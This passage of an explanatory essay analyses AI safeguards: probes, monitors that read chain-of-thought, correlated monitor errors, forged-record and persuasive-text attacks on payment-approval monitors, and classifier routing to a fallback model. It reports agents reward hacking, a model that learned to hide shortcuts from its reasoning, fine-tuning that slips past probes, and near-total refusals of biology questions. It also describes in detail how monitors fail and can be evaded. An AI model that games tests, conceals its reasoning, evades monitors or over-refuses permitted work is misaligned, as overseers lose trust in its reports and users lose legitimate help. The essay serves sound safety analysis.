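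The best evidence on the other side comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets.

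This is partly because a probe responds only to movement along its own weights, so activations can shift a long way in other directions without affecting the score. In the simplest case, a 30-degree rotation would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On the models trained on reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, and only 8% of them lost 0.05 or more, compared with 57% of the probes for private information. Perhaps fine-tuning disturbs a broad distinction, such as whether a request is dangerous, less than a narrow one, such as whether a text contains a phone number. A developer would still have to measure the effect on its own model.

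Probes are usually easy to repair after a model update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the models still represented the property somewhere. Duan also ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations to the old, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Probes can even transfer between unrelated models, though less reliably. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between models from different families using only 600 unlabelled sentences. On several tasks about the content of a prompt, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. They did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, which depends on the model as well as the prompt. On that task, the AUC of one type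 of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) described each text by how far its activations lay from those of several hundred shared examples. Their transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance. But some transfers failed even though a probe trained directly on the new model would have worked well.

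The more serious problem is that a stale probe keeps producing scores with no sign that they have become unreliable, so the owner has to trust a procedure for retesting the probe after every update. More people can also disable the probe, because anyone who can fine-tune the guarded model can do so without changing the probe's weights. A text classifier has an advantage here because it still receives the same kind of input when the owner replaces the guarded model.

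### When the conversations change

A probe can also fail even if the model doesn't change. Google DeepMind found this while building the probes it now uses in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The table gives some of their results, including those for "disguised" attacks, which another model had rewritten as part of a story.

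| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

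The simplest probe missed nearly every long attack because it averaged over the whole prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request raises the average by only about 0.001, even if each of its tokens scores 10. Taking the highest moving average instead solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, as the running maximum probably did in Anthropic's 2025 classifier.

The selected probe uses a small neural network and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. This design reduced both errors without any long prompts in training. Training on long prompts also reduced them, but cost 22 times as much.

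Anthropic compared its probe with text classifiers on exchanges cut off at 20,000 tokens. The probe differs from Google's simplest one in several ways and may well handle long conversations better, but this comparison cannot show whether it does.

The threshold is another weak point. When Tsatsos set it so that the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second test set. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm, and cites earlier work in which simple word counts did as well as probes.

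The claim that probes find what text filters cannot needs qualification. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, its probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is impressive for something that uses so little compute. But the people who wrote the attacks in those exchanges weren't adapting them to this probe. In Google's tests, disguised attacks got past the selected probe about twice as often as they got past Gemini 2.5 Flash.

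The case for using a probe alongside a text-reading model is stronger. In Google's tests, the error rate was lowest when the selected probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. On XSTest, where words alone are a poor guide, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. That classifier only counted short strings of characters, so the result shows that activations contain information beyond word choice. A language model reading the same text might also have found that information.

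### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An AI monitor, a language model that judges another model's behaviour, can read this reasoning and raise an alarm. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a failing program pass its tests, and the agent writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. The code may look normal, but the agent may have written openly in its chain of thought that this is easier than fixing the program. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacks, because the model earns a high score in training without doing the task.

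In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a more capable model, during programming tasks. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. This could help reduce what must be trusted, because the checker can be weaker than the model it checks. People can also read the reasoning themselves and judge whether an alarm was justified, which they can't do with a list of activations.

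The monitor works only if a model that takes a shortcut also writes about it in its reasoning. The owner therefore has to trust the model to be open about cheating, instead of trusting it never to cheat. A model that misbehaved as badly as it could would leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so by the strict count {model} is still a failure set for a monitor that relies on reasoning alone. It is often reasonable to assume that present models are open, but their openness comes from training, and training can also remove it.

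### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

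During training, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

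A monitor that caught every shortcut the reasoning mentioned, and no others, would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who only counted suspicious phrases in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

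The training process therefore belongs to the trusted computing base of any monitor that relies on honest reasoning. This includes the code that calculates rewards, the settings that determine which text it receives, and everyone who can change either. An owner adds a monitor partly in case training has gone wrong, but a single training mistake could leave the model taking shortcuts and the monitor unable to find them. The failure set {model, monitor} is misleading because it treats these as independent failures.

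Part of this new dependency is easy to check, because engineers can inspect or test whether the reward code receives the reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Indirect effects are harder to rule out, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on one might change the other. Developers also need some evidence from outside the reasoning, as Google had from the solutions, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot measure how much the reasoning leaves out.

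In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz turns this into a general rule that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to catch its misbehaviour. The rule partly applies to probes too. When researchers fine-tuned a model against a fixed probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the activations for harmful answers drifted across the probe's boundary until it flagged none of them. But harmful and harmless answers remained separable, and probes that the researchers kept updating could follow the drift. This remedy doesn't work for written reasoning, because updating a monitor can't help it find a sentence that the model has stopped writing.

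The model's design also matters. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth", a technique that can make written reasoning a less faithful guide to what a model is doing. The same report said this problem had not been observed in OpenAI's Astra model. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't yet exist.

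## Several AI monitors checking the same thing

Every monitor misses something, so an obvious precaution is to add another. Suppose a company has a language model check each payment that an AI agent proposes, then adds a second model that can also stop the payment. A bad payment now goes through only if both models miss it, so the failure set grows from {monitor A} to {monitor A, monitor B}. But if monitor B misses the same payments as monitor A, the company still relies on monitor A as much as it did before.

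### How often both monitors miss

Call the two miss rates p1 and p2, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and rises as the monitors miss more of the same cases. The probability that both miss a bad case is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the probability that both monitors would miss if they were independent. The second is the added probability that both miss because their misses are correlated. It follows from the definition of correlation, because √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of an event with probability p.

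Suppose monitor A misses 10% of bad payments and monitor B misses 5%. If their misses were independent, 0.5% of bad payments would get past both. A correlation of 0.26 between their misses adds 0.26 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.7 percentage points, for a total of about 2.2%. The total can't exceed 5%, because monitor B catches the other 95%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of B's misses that A catches |
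|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.26 makes joint misses more than four times as common as they would be if the monitors' misses were independent. The effect is larger for better monitors. If each missed only 1%, the same correlation would make joint misses about 27 times as common.

Two monitors' misses can be correlated even when the monitors have nothing in common except the cases they check. Suppose one fraud in ten is hard to spot, and each monitor misses half of the hard ones at random and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 5% of all frauds. If their misses were independent, 0.25% of frauds would get past both monitors. Here, a quarter of the hard ones do, which is 2.5% of all frauds.

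Software engineers ran into this problem in 1986, when 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-interception program for an experiment by Knight and Leveson. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made two or more programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read. Still, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so several checkers can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

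### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Monitors for AI agents also tend to miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave several language models 560 proposed actions that they should have blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did, so the second model caught only about half of what the first missed. Using a model from another company helped little.

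Pairing one of the models with a list of 174 text-matching rules worked better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but together the two missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Both checked the same text, so a checker that works differently can help without any new evidence. But the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from areas they did not cover.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether monitors make more varied mistakes when they use models' activations instead of the models' answers. They took 15 open models and five datasets of true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, first by asking the models directly and then by applying probes to their activations. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims.

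With probes, joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. By the formula above, the independent part fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' answers. The researchers compared probes only with other probes, so this isn't evidence against pairing a probe with a text reader, as Google and Anthropic do.

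Mixing model families made little difference to joint acceptance. With one type of probe, joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% for two models from the same family to 8.9% for two from different families, although the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With the other type, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an owner would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

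Such a test normally requires known answers. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose giving both monitors a claim and its opposite. If both monitors accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But a monitor can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct verdict. On three of the datasets, the check caught between 5% and 39% of the false claims that two probes had both accepted.

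The problem may also grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more pairs of models agreed on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy alone would explain. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

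Later work has mostly supported this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The best recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, 4.2% of bad payments would get past both monitors in the example above, almost as many as monitor B would miss alone.

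Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was much lower, at 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But when the panels voted, the mixed panel was right less often, 91.5% of the time against 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second dataset, where the frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

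Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families, which together were equivalent to about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong on the same 51, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since an answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

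In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the other models clustered tightly together, but the deviations of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of earlier Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation between two models seems to depend heavily on the task, which is another reason to measure it on the job they will do.

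Running the same model a second time is probably the weakest check to add. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that when a model reasons before it answers, two wrong answers from separate runs are more likely to match.

### When an attacker chooses the case

Like the error rate of a single classifier, all of these rates are averages over a particular set of test cases. Suppose two monitors miss the same 5 frauds in a test set of 1,000, or 0.5%. Someone who works out what those five have in common can submit only frauds of that kind, and nearly all of them will get through. Yang warns that the measured rates are not worst-case figures and would not hold under an attack aimed at the cases both monitors miss.

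Probability is still useful in security. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, defend a probabilistic approach and argue that some lessons about backup systems also apply to attackers. A system's owner is uncertain what an attacker knows and how long the attacker will keep trying, and can reasonably express that uncertainty as a probability. But the chance that an attack gets past both monitors has to be estimated by having people attack both at once, not by multiplying their miss rates on ordinary traffic.

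The owner would learn more by asking whether one piece of text can mislead both monitors. If it can, an attacker needs to succeed only once, even if the monitors rarely make the same mistakes in ordinary use.

### Monitors that read the same document

The most direct way to mislead several monitors at once is to falsify something they all read. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines the same problem in juries. The classical argument for juries is that if each juror is right more often than not and they err independently, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Dietrich and List point out that jurors usually see the same evidence, and prove that in this case, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Similarly, if 3% of forged invoices are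 indistinguishable from real ones, a thousand monitors that read invoices perfectly will still approve that 3%.

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested how far this applies to AI monitors. An agent proposed payments to suppliers, and each monitor had to approve or reject them. Three records contained the correct account and amount: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini ran four small open models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, on each of the three records, which made twelve monitors. Along with its record, each monitor saw the proposed payment, the user's request and a short justification from the agent. An attacker could tamper with a record, which only four monitors read, or with the justification, which all twelve read.

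Zanolini pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before running them. In a pilot study, the attacks that got frauds approved misled quite different groups of monitors from the attacks that got correct payments blocked. This contradicted the pilot's assumption that one list of monitors that fail together would cover every kind of error. Zanolini wrote new hypotheses that treated the two kinds of error separately and tested them on 6,560 new cases.

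Only tampering with a record reliably led monitors to approve a fraud, and it affected only the monitors that read that record. Part of this was built into the experiment, since a monitor can't be misled by a document it never sees. But a forged record misled all four model families, while no text in the justification made any monitor approve most of the frauds it accompanied. Reading the same record was a good predictor of whether two monitors would fail together, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Belonging to the same model family (0.01) and how often they made the same mistakes on ordinary payments (−0.11) were not useful predictors.

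Getting correct payments blocked was easier. Text in the justification could make monitors reject them whichever record the monitors read, though how often this worked depended on the model. All 38 such attacks that targeted one or two model families made the Mistral monitors reject at least half of the payments, but none made the Google monitors reject that many. The effect disappeared when Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors.

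These results suggest approving a payment when monitors reading at least two different records approve it, however many others object. In the pre-registered test, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate in training, blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority blocked 57%. The two-record rule and the weighted vote each approved about 0.1% of frauds.

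Zanolini also tested larger models, though without pre-registering those runs. The persuasive text never changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and it changed Gemini 4 Argon's once. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments that had such text in the justification. But when a record was forged, even Opus and Astra gave the wrong verdict every time they read it, because they had no other record to check it against.

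### When no voting rule can work

Zanolini calls a rule safe if it never approves a bad payment and live if it never blocks a good one. A rule can be safe by rejecting everything or live by approving everything, so the hard part is being both.

Suppose there are only three monitors: a language model that reads the invoice, another that reads the portal, and a rule engine. The rule engine is ordinary software that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record, so persuasive text has no effect on it. On Monday the agent proposes a correct payment, but an attacker uses persuasive text to make both language models reject it, and only the rule engine approves. On Tuesday the agent proposes a fraudulent payment, and the attacker has forged the accounting record. Both language models correctly reject the payment, and again only the rule engine approves.

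The votes are identical on both days, so any rule must give the same answer on both, whatever its threshold or weights. If it approves, Tuesday's fraud goes through, and if it rejects, it blocks Monday's correct payment.

A safe and live rule exists only if, whenever an attack makes some monitors reject a good payment, no other attack could trick all the monitors that still approve it into approving a fraud. In the example, replacing the language model on the portal with a second rule engine would meet this condition, because any one attack would then leave at least two monitors that read different records and still give the right answer.

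Zanolini pre-registered the prediction that the twelve monitors would meet this condition, but they did not. One attack caused ten of them to reject correct payments. The two that still approved the payments both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could have made them approve a fraud. The failure was narrow, because the cut-off was 50% and the attack misled several of the ten on only 50% to 65% of payments. But Zanolini had set the cut-off in advance and reports the worst-case claim as a negative result.

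Adding a rule engine that checked the accounting record restored the condition. Under the same attack, the rule engine and the two invoice readers still approved, so the approvals came from two records. In this larger group of thirteen, which Zanolini had pre-registered as a secondary test, the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote count blocked 5.8%.

The repair covers only the attacks in the study. Someone who forged the accounting record and persuaded all twelve language models could still get a correct payment blocked. Zanolini calculates that a company would need three monitors that nobody can persuade, each reading a separate record, to rule this out. If all three records were structured tables, three rule engines could do the job without any AI. Zanolini accepts this for the payment task but argues that AI monitors are needed where someone has to read an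 e-mail or judge whether a payment makes sense.

The exact figures probably won't transfer to other settings, because the payments were artificial and the four main models were small. Zanolini also improved the monitors' instructions before collecting any attack data, and acknowledges that this plausibly explains why they were so hard to persuade to approve fraud. The two-record rule depends on that resistance, because text that could persuade models to approve a fraud would work on all the monitors at once, whichever record they read. Zanolini cites other research in which persuasive text got harmful actions past the monitors of coding agents. Whether a payment is correct can also be checked against several independent records, but no such records exist for whether an e-mail is appropriate.

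### Choosing a second monitor

The two-record rule changes what the company has to trust. Suppose the policy is "no payment to the wrong account" and the agent is hostile. If three monitors all read the invoice, {invoice} is a failure set under any method of voting, because a good forgery convinces all three. Under the two-record rule, the attacker has to falsify a pair of records, such as {invoice, accounting record}. The company now relies on the people and systems that can alter each record, and on their being separate. If the portal copies its account numbers from the accounting system, the portal and accounting records count as one. The company still has to trust something, but much of that trust concerns who has permission to edit a database, which people can check far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

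Giving monitors separate evidence, where it is available, should take priority over using a more accurate model or one from another family, because no model can detect a perfect forgery if the forged document is all it reads.

Making one monitor more accurate can help more than replacing it with a model from another family, but only if it catches cases that the other monitor misses. Suppose the monitors with miss rates of 10% and 5% belong to one family and have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within families. Both then miss 2.9% of bad payments. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 2.2%. Keeping the family but halving monitor B's miss rate to 2.5% lowers it to 1.9%. When Yang added rules that cut a rule list's miss rate by a fifth, combinations of the list with three language models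 caught nothing new, because the models were already catching those cases.

Using monitors from different model families is worthwhile if it doesn't reduce accuracy, but an owner shouldn't expect much benefit. In principle, using different families matters more as monitors improve, because correlation accounts for a growing share of the cases they all miss. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

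A better reason to choose a monitor from a different family than the guarded model is that a monitor resembling the model may be too lenient with it. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This matters most for something like the chemistry assistant, where every filter works from the same conversation and there is no second record to check it against.

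## Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A developer also has to decide what to do with requests that a filter flags. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older, less capable model answer most of the requests that its classifiers flagged. The router is the component that decides which model answers, and the fallback model is the less capable one.

### What happens to a flagged request

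Suppose a user of Claude's website asks Fable 5 how a toxin damages nerve cells. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can trigger them. If they flag the request, the system reruns it on a model from Anthropic's Opus series. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user does, the classifiers may flag the conversation again because it still contains the original request.

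When software uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API), flagged requests by default get a refusal with a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Developers can choose to have these requests go to Opus instead.

Anthropic has changed some of the fallbacks since the launch, and had moved biology to the newer Opus 5 by early August.

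| Area | At launch, June 2026 | With Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Developing frontier language models | Fable, with hidden limits | Opus 5 |
| Copying Claude's abilities into other models | Opus 4.8 | Refusal, if the request tries to extract Claude's reasoning |

### How often it happens

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable would fall back to a weaker model on most requests about biology and chemistry. In August, Anthropic described the original setting as "almost all biology queries blocked". Both descriptions fit the 5% figure because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. Outside testers, who ask more science questions than most users, saw more fallbacks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing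 firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and that another firm, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail, so people could now ask Fable about lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate with the announcement. The drop in fallbacks alone doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

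The same caution applies to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them.

Having a fallback lets a developer flag requests on weaker suspicion. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm that flagging it would prevent, and C the cost of flagging it if it is harmless. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × H, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so flagging is better whenever

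p > C / (C + H)

Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and answering a dangerous one does 1,000. The developer should then refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the developer can send requests to Opus instead of refusing them. If this does only 0.1 units of harm to a harmless user, and Opus could do a tenth of the harm on a dangerous request, then sending a dangerous request to Opus prevents 900 units of harm, and the threshold falls to about 0.011%. The classifier can use a threshold roughly nine times lower, which should reduce the number of dangerous requests it misses. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits Anthropic's decision to launch with very broad classifiers and narrow them later.

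### What each path depends on

Anthropic might want a policy that no member of the public gets dangerous help beyond what Opus could give. A stricter policy is that nobody gets dangerous help at all. The table counts Fable's classifiers as one component, and "routing software" means the ordinary code that acts on their output.

| Policy | Flagged request | Unflagged request |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous help beyond what Opus can give | {routing software, Fable} | {classifier, Fable} |
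| No dangerous help at all | {routing software, Fable} and {Opus, Opus's safeguards} | {classifier, Fable} |

If the owner doesn't trust Fable to refuse, Fable drops out of every set, leaving {routing software} or {classifier}.

The full-strength model answers any request that the classifier doesn't flag, including risky ones it misses. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, and Anthropic says the two perform about equally well in sessions without a fallback. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same Poisson reasoning as for the earlier classifiers, that is compatible with a true rate of about one such jailbreak per 330 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

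For a flagged request, the first policy holds however badly Opus behaves, because Opus can't give help beyond its abilities. The main attraction of the design is that the owner has to judge what Opus can do, but doesn't have to trust its training or its willingness to refuse.

Testing a model gives only an estimate of what it can do. As with James Anderson's tiger teams, finding nothing proves little, because the testers may have asked badly or the model may have held back. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 without its usual training to refuse, the model still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small share of hazardous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions. The trials are also small. In one, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Tests of a fallback model face the same problems. Axios' *Anthropic releases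 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states flatly that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which no such test could establish.

Opus can also do some harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after outside researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. The stricter policy therefore depends on Opus and its safeguards. But the public can choose Opus directly, so sending their requests to it usually gives them nothing they couldn't already get.

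The exception is when Opus builds on Fable's work. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer and the developer has turned on the API's fallback, Opus continues from the text already sent. When an application runs several AI agents at once, only the flagged agent moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable. Testing Opus alone would not measure what the two models can do together.

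The limit on harm also changes when Anthropic changes the fallback model. The system card originally named "the most recent Claude Opus model" as the default, so each new Opus release could have raised the limit automatically. Newer Opus models also aren't weaker than Fable 5 at everything. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, and Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score, but the fallback still has to be weaker at the dangerous task in question.

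Anthropic has kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Opus 5 nevertheless has its own probe and classifier, which send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have used a similar arrangement for decades. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, a way to use a complicated controller safely by keeping a simple one ready to replace it.

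Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

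A machine's controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state, one from which the simple controller can keep it safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car is at distance d and can brake at a rate a, it can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

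v ≤ √(2ad)

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 100 metres only if it is going no faster than 40 metres per second. At 45 it can no longer stop in time, so the switch must act before the car reaches the limit of 40. If the switch checks ten times a second, a car at 40 metres per second covers 4 metres between checks, so the switch needs at least that much margin, and more if the car could be accelerating. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems (2020)* describes the general method for calculating the margin from the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the system's state can change.

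The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal controller runs new, complex software, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

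In a Simplex system, engineers verify the switch and the simple controller so they don't have to verify the complex one. If they assume the complex controller may do anything, the failure sets for "never hit the wall" are {switch}, {simple controller} and whatever those two need to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance (2017)* points out that an operating system fault can break the guarantee by crashing the switch or the simple controller.

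Fable's safeguards have the same three parts, but nobody has verified any of them in this sense. The switch is a set of trained classifiers, and the fallback is another large language model. Anthropic also uses what it calls a "safety margin", flagging requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the dangerous ones. There is no formula for the right width of this margin, because nobody has defined what counts as a recoverable state in a conversation.

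Simplex also keeps its guarantee when the complex controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the verification after such a change, and that it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Improving a driving program doesn't change where the wall is, but a more capable Fable makes each risky request the classifier misses more dangerous.

Using Opus as the fallback doesn't make the system unsafe just because Opus is unverified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a system can stay safe even when its fallback controller is also unverified, provided that software makes the right checks while the system runs. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe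 commands. But those checks depend on software being able to test exactly for a collision, and it can't test exactly for a dangerous answer.

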